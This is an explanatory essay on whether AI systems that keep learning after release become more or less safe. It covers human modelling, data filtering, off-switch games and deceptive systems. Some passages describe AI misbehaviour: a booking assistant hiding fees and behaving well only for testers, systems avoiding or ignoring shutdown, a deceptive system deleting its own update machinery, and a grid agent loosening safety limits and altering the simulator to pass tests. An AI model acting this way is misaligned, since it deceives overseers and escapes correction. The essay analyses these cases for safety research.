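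Even a system that knows nothing about people can produce designs that fool them. When builders reject a strange design, adjust the system and try again, they select for versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts only when someone rejects a version, whereas a system that models its judges can fit each design to them as it produces it. Learning after release narrows that difference. A company that updates its assistant's weights every night from customers' ratings applies the outside pressure 365 times as often as one that revises its assistant once a year. The share of bad work that passes can then creep up from 5% towards 60% without any single update looking alarming.

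The argument holds only if a system both knows about its reviewers and is rewarded for using that knowledge. A system that designs railways could have an accurate model of its reviewers without that model affecting its designs. But assistants trained on people's ratings meet both conditions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

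### Knowledge that carries over to other ends

The task limits how much the booking assistant can gain from learning about fares. Every trip has some cheapest sensible itinerary, and once the assistant can find it, learning more about fares doesn't help. Little of this knowledge is useful for anything else. For example, knowing which morning train meets the Lisbon flight doesn't help the assistant hide a mistake or resist a shutdown.

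A travel-booking assistant might learn that customers stop reading after the third line of a message. It could then put a warning about a tight connection first, but the same knowledge would help it hide a baggage fee lower down, or get an employee to approve a request for wider access to the company's systems. If it learns that staff check only bookings above €2,000, it has learned where errors go unnoticed. If it learns to recognise the testing team's accounts, it could behave well for testers and differently for everyone else. Each of these facts would help with almost any aim the assistant might have, including one its makers never intended, because none of them is about travel. This kind of learning also has no natural limit, since there is always another customer, reviewer or procedure to learn about.

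Kumar and Garrabrant approach the same danger through programming errors. They summarise the worry in one sentence: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Even builders with a correct theory of safe AI might implement it wrongly, so they should want every similar system to be safe too. A puzzle-solving system with a faulty objective would pursue the wrong puzzles. A system with a detailed record of what people value would pursue what they most want to avoid if a programmer reversed a plus or minus sign. If the system tries to satisfy people's values, an accurate record of them also gives outsiders something to threaten. And a system that breaks into secure computers, hides its activity or manipulates its operators is more likely to succeed if it can predict their mistakes.

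Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *mind crime*. And a system that predicts how people pursue goals might contain parts that pursue goals of their own. They think human modelling raises this second risk only slightly.

One reader objected to the sentence about design space with an example. A police department might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives can solve, and the reader asked whether anyone would oppose this because the model was too close to one that plans the perfect crime. Nobody would, because the model can't act and isn't rewarded for deceiving anyone. Knowledge of people becomes dangerous in a system that can act on them and gains from doing so.

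Garrabrant later explained more precisely what he meant by closeness in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of that conversation. Garrabrant still thought a system that models people might start to manipulate them, but he now worried more that an overseer who inspected the system's internal workings could not tell modeling from manipulation. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that reasons about a person for legitimate purposes from one that is trying to manipulate that person. It follows that overseers could enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more easily than a ban on manipulation alone.

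If a system learns through written notes, a company could apply such a ban without special tools. It could read the booking assistant's memory store, keep lessons about airlines, and delete lessons about what earns five stars. But "this customer wants daytime departures" is also a fact about a person, and the assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't keep facts like that.

The contrast between tasks and people also weakens when the task is dangerous. A model that works in virology or computer security can do harm with what its makers wanted it to learn. Learning about fares also involves learning about people, because airlines set fares by predicting how much travellers will pay. The argument is best read as a claim about how many harmful plans a piece of knowledge would serve. Knowledge of people would serve many, because nearly every harmful plan requires getting past somebody.

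### Designs that would leave people out

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described an AI of this kind before Kumar and Garrabrant wrote their essay. In *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for ideas about AI safety, he defines it as an AI whose design stops it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. *Genie* is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. According to the entry, *behaviorist* refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his followers, from a period when it was unfashionable to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

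Yudkowsky hoped that limiting an AI's understanding of minds would ease several problems at once, including deception and manipulation of its programmers. An AI that understood matter and machines extremely well, but hardly understood minds, could still do very important work. He considered this one of the few proposals that would make a system safer without making it useless, though most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain.

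A system that avoids modeling people in detail looks hard to build, even in outline. Its builders would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people have partly shaped. They would also need an approved class of simplified human models, detailed enough to be useful but too crude to support manipulation. One alternative is a system that does not modify itself and that its programmers fully understand, with people approving each new subject before the system studies it. Yudkowsky points out that such a system might propose a new subject every second. People would then have to make 86,400 decisions a day, and a single wrong approval could defeat the purpose.

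Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, commented sceptically under the entry. He wrote that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he doubted that doing so would make the problem much easier. He argued that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something must be deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble in some other way.

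Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), a version closer to current methods. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use tools that examine its internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. Such a model would be much less able to trick people than one that understands human behaviour in detail. It might also be less likely to develop goals of its own, since modelling agents such as humans may make a model more like an agent.

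Hubinger doubts that confining a model to technical subjects would be enough. The most capable such model might still acquire goals that conflict with people's, and a model that considered only technical problems could design another model without that limit. Even so, the benefits could be very large, since work on protein folding and nanotechnology needs little knowledge of psychology. Hubinger thinks the proposal's main weakness is that STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It could therefore speed up technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

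In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considers a more limited form of ignorance. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions, and people grade its answers. The system can score well by answering honestly, or by giving the answers it predicts the graders would give, which Christiano calls the *instrumental policy*. Both produce the same answers whenever the graders are right, so the developers cannot tell from the grades alone which one the system has learned. The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn, especially if the system already has a good model of people that it can reuse. Hiding information about people, or about the details of the training, would make the graders' answers harder to predict and might make the system more likely to answer honestly.

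Christiano rejects the idea for now. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, so he considers some leakage inevitable. A moderate amount might be harmless, but it would make him uncomfortable. Hiding information also cannot prevent a related failure, in which the system works out how people picture the world using only the questions and grades it receives in training. More generally, he objects that the method's safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He compares this to *security through obscurity*, which means protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret. He would rather find methods that work even when a system has a good model of people.

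His objection is more serious for a system that learns in use. The developer controls what the system reads before release, but afterward customers add to it every day, and a fact that was secret in January may appear in a conversation in March.

It would also be hard to check whether the facts had stayed hidden. A comment under Christiano's post considers training a second program to extract facts about people from the model's internal workings, and then training the model until the program fails. The test would be informative only if the program did not already have those facts, but training it on questions about people will teach it about people. If the developers limit its training time or computing power to prevent this, the model may still hold the facts in a form the program cannot recognise.

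### Useful work teaches a system about people

In their own essay, Kumar and Garrabrant discuss the difficulties of avoiding human models. The most basic is that people want things they cannot fully specify. A customer who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon does not expect four changes and an overnight wait at an airport, and an assistant has to understand something about travellers to work this out. Researchers have therefore moved towards methods that infer what people want from what they do or approve of. Assistance games, in which a system treats a person's behaviour as evidence of their goals, require a human model.

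Even tasks that seem unrelated to people carry some information about them. A transit system is for passengers, so its specification contains assumptions about when they travel and how far they will walk. A collection of puzzles reveals something about what its creators found interesting and how hard they expected people to find the puzzles. Some human abilities may also be so valuable that copying them is the best way to build a capable system, and Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that people's preferences would be hard to separate from those abilities.

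In the conversation that Bensinger published, Shah began by arguing that a system's task determines how much it learns about people, whatever feedback its developers use. If developers score only the results of a physics system, their feedback can contain almost no information about people. But many safety researchers also want people to check how a system reaches its results, in case it gets right answers by dangerous means. Garrabrant and Shah came to agree that this oversight would teach the system a good deal about its overseers, because people have no human-independent standard for judging reasoning. Shah said he had not appreciated this point before the conversation. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that checking the process might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, but by only about 1% in a sales system.

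Developers therefore face a choice between two dangers. If they leave the system's reasoning alone, it may develop methods nobody would have approved. If they supervise its reasoning, they teach it how its supervisors think. Garrabrant considered the two dangers different in kind and wanted researchers to study both, since he was not satisfied with any of the available approaches. Shah thought supervision was far more likely to succeed and would have put no resources into the alternative. Much of the disagreement came from Shah's greater confidence that overseers can detect manipulation.

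Shah accepted that a technical AI without knowledge of people would be less risky at a level somewhat above human ability, but at much higher levels it frightened him more than a supervised system would. A very capable system with goals would seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it, and it might very quickly learn enough to deceive them. This concern matters particularly for systems that learn in use, because they may not stay ignorant of people. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on the approach forever, only for long enough to obtain something useful.

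Both of them thought that AI could do some valuable technical work without a general understanding of people. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He expected that learning from people would usually be the easier way to learn general reasoning. The companies that make chat assistants have taken that route, training language models on enormous collections of human writing that include advertisements, love letters, scams and advice on how to pass an inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant had contrasted training on human text and video with training in computer-generated worlds, which they thought much less likely to produce human models. They also recommended that designers decide early whether a system should model people at all, a decision the developers of today's assistants made when they chose the training text.

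Learning in use can still be harmful, because general knowledge of people differs from knowledge of particular people. At release, the booking assistant's language model can already write a competent essay on why people accept the first offer they see. It has no information about which of the company's customers do so, what the company's quality team checks on Fridays, or which phrases lead a particular manager to approve a refund. It can acquire these facts only in use, and they would make the quality team's review less effective. The facts about customers may also be the most commercially valuable part of what it learns, so the company has a motive to let it keep them.

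### What filtering removes and what use can restore

Developers can still filter the training text to keep out particular subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on sensitive subjects. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, or nearly 35 million of 410 million.

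The test was a public set of four-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Many were easy to guess, and anyone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each possible answer separately, so it could not compare them.

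| Test | Unfiltered model | Model with the strictest filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, choosing among four answers | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Sensitive biology, rating each answer separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | – |

The filtered model did no better than chance when it could not compare the answers, and it lost only half a point on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant papers, for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid a leading method of suppression. An assistant that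 kept learning only about fares would therefore be unlikely to recover what a filter had removed about viruses.

Filtering training data is much less promising for knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. They found it gave little protection against propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. Nearly every document contains general knowledge of people, because a person wrote it, usually for other people. A filter that removed this knowledge would leave very little text for training.

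Even where filtering works, it limits only what a model has learned by the time of release. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on research abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. A memory store supplies text in the same way. An assistant could save a passage from one customer's document and use it in another customer's conversation, with no change to its weights. One suppression method that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped models from using such passages, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with passages that contained the answers. A system that both updates its weights and keeps notes would receive that combination in its normal work.

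When the weights do change, the amount of text needed to restore lost knowledge varies widely between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on strictly filtered data caught up with an unfiltered one after 350 rounds of training, including 92 million tokens on the missing subject. Researchers had tried to remove the knowledge from another model after training, and it needed only 50 rounds and 13 million tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering was up to ten times as robust as removal after training in models with 1.8 billion weights. However, larger models needed less new text to recover, relative to the computing used to train them originally.

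The lowest figure comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion weights. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Glarou and Jaggi raised this to 2.09 million tokens by also training the model, at regular intervals, to do badly on some of the removed documents. Their result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues', because predicting the next word of a medical paper depends largely on vocabulary and style and is probably easier to relearn than answering examination questions. But it shows that how long a filter lasts depends on what the developer needs the model not to do.

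A busy product takes in a lot of text compared with these amounts. If the booking assistant held 10,000 conversations a day of 1,000 tokens each, it would take in 10 million tokens daily and reach 92 million in just over nine days. That alone would not restore a filtered subject such as virology, because travellers seldom discuss it. Learning from star ratings probably also extracts less from each conversation than training directly on the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge would find suitable text expensive, and the data and questions for the test they used cost more than $200,000. By contrast, every conversation contains some information about how customers react, and customers provide it free.

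## The case that continued learning makes systems safer

Any system will make mistakes in situations its testers didn't anticipate, but one that keeps learning can stop repeating them. A booking assistant's conversations, for example, can teach it about its mistakes as well as its customers. Some researchers therefore think that learning after release makes systems safer, and a few argue that freezing a system is more dangerous than letting it learn.

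### Retraining on what actually happens

Paul Christiano stated this idea most precisely in 2021. He asked how much of the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want would remain in a *low-stakes* situation, where no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. In such a situation, people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

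Behaviour learned in familiar situations may fail in unfamiliar ones, so testers normally have to guess which situations a system will face. In a low-stakes setting they don't have to, because the system can learn from new situations as they arise. If an airline strike leads many stranded travellers to contact a booking assistant, it may handle the first of them badly, but the company can retrain it on those conversations so that it handles later ones better. Each bad booking does little harm, so the total harm while the system adjusts is also small.

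Christiano's mathematical version uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up.
- T is the total number of decisions.

He aims to limit the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to some fixed multiple of ρk√T. If that multiple is one, the limit is as follows.

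| ρ | k | T | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The limit on total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks as the system stays in use. The last row shows the case where a single decision can be disastrous. If an ordinary decision is worth about 1, a million of them are worth about a million, but the formula allows a loss a million times larger than that, so the limit is not useful in this case. Christiano requires ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining, to be small compared with everything at stake. In particular, AI systems must be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training quickly.

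The argument works because the losses from individual decisions add up to the total loss. Christiano values each decision as if every later one will be right. Suppose handling three bookings perfectly would be worth 100. If the assistant gets only the first wrong, the result is worth 98. If it gets the first two wrong, the result is worth 97, and if it gets all three wrong, 93. The losses from the three decisions are 2, 1 and 4, which add up to the total loss of 7. Training that keeps the average loss per decision small therefore keeps the total small. The loss from a decision includes any delayed harm it causes.

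Continued learning helps by reducing k. The loss from any one decision is at most ρ, so the formula is informative only once T exceeds k². An assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day and updates every night has a k of about 10,000. It would need 100 million conversations, or 27 years, to reach that threshold. With hourly updates it would take about 17 days, and with yearly retraining more than three million years. These are worst-case limits, and real systems would usually do far better, but they show how strongly the guarantee depends on how often the system updates.

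It also depends on two assumptions. The standard proof covers only *convex* losses, meaning that a plot of the system's error against its weights forms a single bowl, so steps downhill lead towards the best setting. A neural network's error has many separate valleys. Christiano still expected a similar limit to hold. He reasoned that training's failure to find the best weights handicaps well-behaved and badly behaved systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He presented this as a plausible argument, not a proof.

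The other assumption is that the training signal measures exactly how good each decision was. Christiano assumed this deliberately, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from other problems. The assumption fails for the booking assistant because star ratings also reward flattery and good timing, and faster retraining would teach it those tactics sooner. Christiano also warned that a system can cause harm even when the stakes are low. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, their position can deteriorate through thousands of small changes.

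### A machine that gains by asking

Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley, begin with the objective that Christiano set aside. They assume that nobody can write down what people want, so the machine has to keep learning it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the basic *assistance game*. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them. Because they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so neither behaviour has to be specified in advance.

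The booking assistant's nightly update treats star ratings as the goal. In an assistance game, the system would instead treat ratings as evidence of what customers want. If it had data showing that customers rated the trip before seeing the baggage fee, it would give those ratings less weight.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to study when a machine would let people turn it off. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. U may be negative, and only the person knows it. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. The table gives the payoff they both receive.

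| Robot's move | Person switches it off | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of an assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as the assistant can tell, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which make up 40% of cases and would be worth −20 to her on average.

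Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the person approves exactly those actions that benefit her. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof relies on the robot treating the person's choice as information about the action. If the robot regarded the pressing of the off switch as a random event, waiting would never beat choosing the better of acting and stopping. Waiting also has no advantage for a machine that is certain of its objective, and such a machine does better to disable the switch whenever it expects the person to press it by mistake.

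The assistant has reason to ask Alice because it is uncertain about what she wants, and learning reduces that uncertainty. In Neth's next example, the assistant has become fairly sure of Alice's tastes, and the hotel's value to her lies between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5. An assistant that keeps learning about Alice will have less and less to gain from her answer, unless her wishes change or it allows for the chance that it has misunderstood them.

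### Where the reason to defer gives out

People make mistakes, and a machine that knows this has less reason to wait for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose estimates follow a bell curve, they express its incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

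Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices don't depend on the action's value, the first term is zero, and the robot does at least as well by ignoring her.

Neth shows that even a small chance that Alice's answer is misleading, because she misspoke or is deceiving herself, can make booking without asking the better choice. In the example where the assistant is fairly sure of her tastes, this happens once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. For the first hotel, where the assistant knows much less, the threshold is about 31%. Continued learning therefore gives the assistant less reason to ask and lowers the error rate at which booking without asking becomes the better choice.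 Neth adds that an assistant that asks might still not defer, because it could decide that Alice is probably mistaken and book anyway.

His other objection is that the proof that free information never hurts applies only to a machine that maximises average value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers may want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, and such a machine can sometimes choose to decline free information. Following the rules of probability exactly also takes too much computation for real systems, so a sensible machine would have to allow for its own errors.

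Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their model, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide. Critics call the general problem *fully updated deference*. People may tell an uncertain machine that it should accept shutdown because they know something about its true goal that it does not. But the machine would do better still to learn that goal by watching them, and once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer.

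A defender can answer that a machine that really knew what people want would also know how much they value being able to stop it. The danger is a machine that has finished learning and reached the wrong answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A system chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the risky action appears to be worth 2 or 54. The faulty system always takes the risk, whatever the person tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative.

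Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty system expects to gain by ignoring it. If the designers force the system to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which she could press it. More experience will not correct the fault either, because the system interprets everything it sees using the wrong formula. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

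A machine's private information can also weaken its reason to wait, even when its objective is right and the person makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that obtains a program to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely.

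| User's system | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to approve when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. The user benefits here from being bypassed, but the example shows that a perfectly well-meaning machine may still avoid its off switch, and that an outside observer could not easily distinguish it from a machine with bad intentions. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the machine defer less often. They proved that a machine can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows,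 but months of learning in use would tend to move a system away from that condition.

Making the machine extremely unsure would not solve these problems, because it would then ask about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, caution reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem would be worse for general-purpose assistants.

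Experiments with assistance games have also been small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier ones mostly involved about ten possible goals or fewer, in simple grid worlds, and extends the method to a setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Recent theory has moved closer to learning in use. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and compares the total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. Like Christiano's limit, this measures the reward lost while learning. But the guarantee applies when both partners follow the paper's algorithms, which a real customer will not do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise observes that the person's best move depends partly on what the robot currently believes, which would be hard for someone booking a flight to take into account.

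### Fixed systems in a changing world

The arguments so far concern using continued learning to correct a system. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a system can also become unsafe because it stops learning. They consider systems that still receive a score during use but are too limited to behave perfectly in every situation they meet, and argue that the best such systems never stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop, because it has nothing left to learn.

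They identify four kinds of change after release: a system's own actions change the data it receives next, its surroundings change for outside reasons such as the seasons or wear on a machine, the people in charge change their goals, and entirely new situations arise. Behdin and colleagues simulated a swinging pendulum whose joint rusted. A fixed controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

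Their main commercial example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began using a system that learns from its results which driver to send to each passenger. Each choice moves a driver, which changes the choices available a minute later. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new methods and compared the outcomes. The new method let drivers complete millions more rides a year, added more than $30 million in annual revenue and shortened waits for pickup. Lyft's engineers still said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

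Behdin and colleagues also cite Cursor's edit-suggestion tool, which handles more than 400 million requests a day and collects fresh data for each update in 1.5 to 2 hours. The tool came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of those they saw. These figures are weaker evidence than Lyft's, because Cursor's tool is trained to increase acceptance, while Lyft's system cannot distort the measurement of how long passengers wait. None of the figures measures safety directly.

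Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed system does not stay as safe as it was during testing. As the world changes, the system either gets worse or needs human intervention, both of which they consider risky. They add that a learning system could adopt new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

This is an argument against freezing a system and leaving it in use for years, but it is weaker against regular retraining, which is what the large developers do. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a way of adapting, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, and would like the system to decide for itself. When people make that decision, though, they can also test the new version, so the evidence supports frequent updates more strongly than updates without a human check. Behdin and colleagues also advise companies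 to monitor the system continuously and keep a fallback version in case the learner misbehaves. They limit their case to systems with a score that people can trust, because a worn-out sensor, for example, can teach a system the wrong lessons.

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal that a system should keep learning to be safe, much as an immune system develops by meeting threats. Developers start with a system they have verified to be safe within some margin. Each update trains the system against simulated attacks and must bring it back within the margin, so that safety carries over from one version to the next. If something unforeseen makes this process fail, the developers halt the system, redefine the margin and restart from a verified version.

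The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, and it is only as reliable as the check at each step. If each nightly update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the margin unnoticed, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 31%. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their comparison with biology, since a species survives the death of individuals, but a single failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible.

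### Learning up to the last step

Evan Hubinger's reply to the hope that continued learning would prevent dangerous aims depends on that kind of failure. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, he argued that learning in use changes very little. If the booking assistant updates its weights after every conversation, its weights at the start of conversation 1,001 are the product of training on the first 1,000. A company could have produced the same weights by training the assistant on those conversations in a laboratory, then released it for one conversation. In this sense, any learning system at step t is one that its developers trained on steps 1 to t − 1 and then deployed.

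If ordinary training can produce a system whose aim resembles the intended one only during training, the same amount of learning in use can too. Hubinger thought the real difference was where the learning takes place. Learning in use is more dangerous because its mistakes affect customers, while mistakes in training usually happen in a sealed-off environment.

A system that makes a mistake at step t will, in most cases, learn from it at step t + 1, which is why Christiano's limit works. Hubinger argues that a catastrophe is different because, by definition, nobody can recover from it, so later learning comes too late. Another participant pointed out that the harm need not be global. A system could escape correction by disrupting the training process at step t, which would prevent any later update.

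Christiano's and Hubinger's views are compatible, because Christiano assumed that no small group of decisions could do great damage, while Hubinger was discussing a decision that could. The equivalence also has limits as an argument against learning in use. It implies that an updated system is no more likely to have a bad aim than one its developers trained on identical data, but a developer in a laboratory would choose the data and test the result before deployment.

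The questioner was mainly worried about a deceptive system, one that hides a bad aim until it can act on it safely. Constant updates might make it harder for such a system to act, because an update could change it sooner than a person could shut it down. Hubinger agreed that continued learning might make it harder for a deceptive system to turn against its makers, but he did not think this was necessarily good, because people might lose the warning that an early, failed attempt would give them. He expected that a system that waited would still try eventually, even if it had to gamble.

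The protection also depends on the system doing something that training can correct. Training changes a system in response to what it does, so if a deceptive system behaves well, there is little pressure to remove its hidden aim. Another participant described how such a system could produce what its training rewards until it gets a chance to edit its own code and delete the part that applies the updates. Frequent updates can reduce that opportunity only if people also keep the system from accessing the machinery that retrains it.

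### Correcting the objective in time

Continued learning might still prevent a catastrophe if it corrected the objective before the system could do irreversible harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides the most relevant recent theory. It examines what happens when developers score a system on outcomes, not on how the system reaches them, using a score that is fixed in advance and differs from what people want.

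One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes raise its score and make a major blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would be much safer because it could not get its changes into the system.

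The designer could forbid these particular tricks, but the agent might find others. Marklund and colleagues prove that a fixed score can be safe with a very capable agent only if it contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of specifying a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the greatest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If p is small, most outcomes on a list of safe ones would turn out to be unattainable, so the list has to be long. For the coding agent, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

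The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that others are too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the problem would remain, but leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

They suggest two remedies. One is to limit the agent's capability, and they show that a suitably restrained agent can do better than no agent. Developers already do this by keeping a system close to an earlier version or by stopping its training early, both of which limit what it learns about its surroundings. The other is to keep updating the objective during use. The designer can give feedback as the agent acts, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of what people want. They expect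 this to work better than fixing the objective at the start, but leave the question of when it can prevent catastrophe to future research.

The two remedies show that "continued learning" can either raise or lower risk. If the booking assistant keeps learning how to earn stars while its company never revises the star rating, it gets better at pursuing a flawed objective, and the company gives up the protection of stopping its training. If the company instead keeps improving its account of what customers want, the flaw may shrink. A product could do both at once, and the outcome would then depend on which kind of learning went faster. Marklund and colleagues also do not assume that frozen systems are safe. A frozen system might behave as though it were pursuing an objective, and they call for research into when that is dangerous.

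*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) gives a way to measure the damage an agent does by comparing its results with two reference points. One is the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The other, usually far lower, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. If these were 100 and 0, a robot that broke a vase might leave the world at 99.99, while an agent that left it at 20 would have undone 80% of the benefits people started with.

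Continual correction helps only if it arrives while the loss is still small. In the grid example, engineers could restore the sensor limits if they noticed the change on the first day. But the agent has also altered the simulator that was supposed to alert them, so the feedback that should correct its objective would show no problem.

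## The case that the kind of update decides the risk

Engineers can undo a harmful change only if they can find it, which depends partly on where a system stores what it learns. Some researchers therefore think that whether a system learns in use is the wrong question. Most current products do, since every chat model learns within a session and many keep notes between sessions. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, continued learning is much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and people cannot read them, and more dangerous still when many copies share them. Updates can be more or less bounded, readable and widely shared.

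### Two booking assistants

Suppose two travel companies start with the same booking assistant. The first freezes the weights and lets the assistant write lessons in a text file that it reads before every conversation. The second adjusts the weights each night. Both assistants learn that warnings about tight connections lower their ratings.

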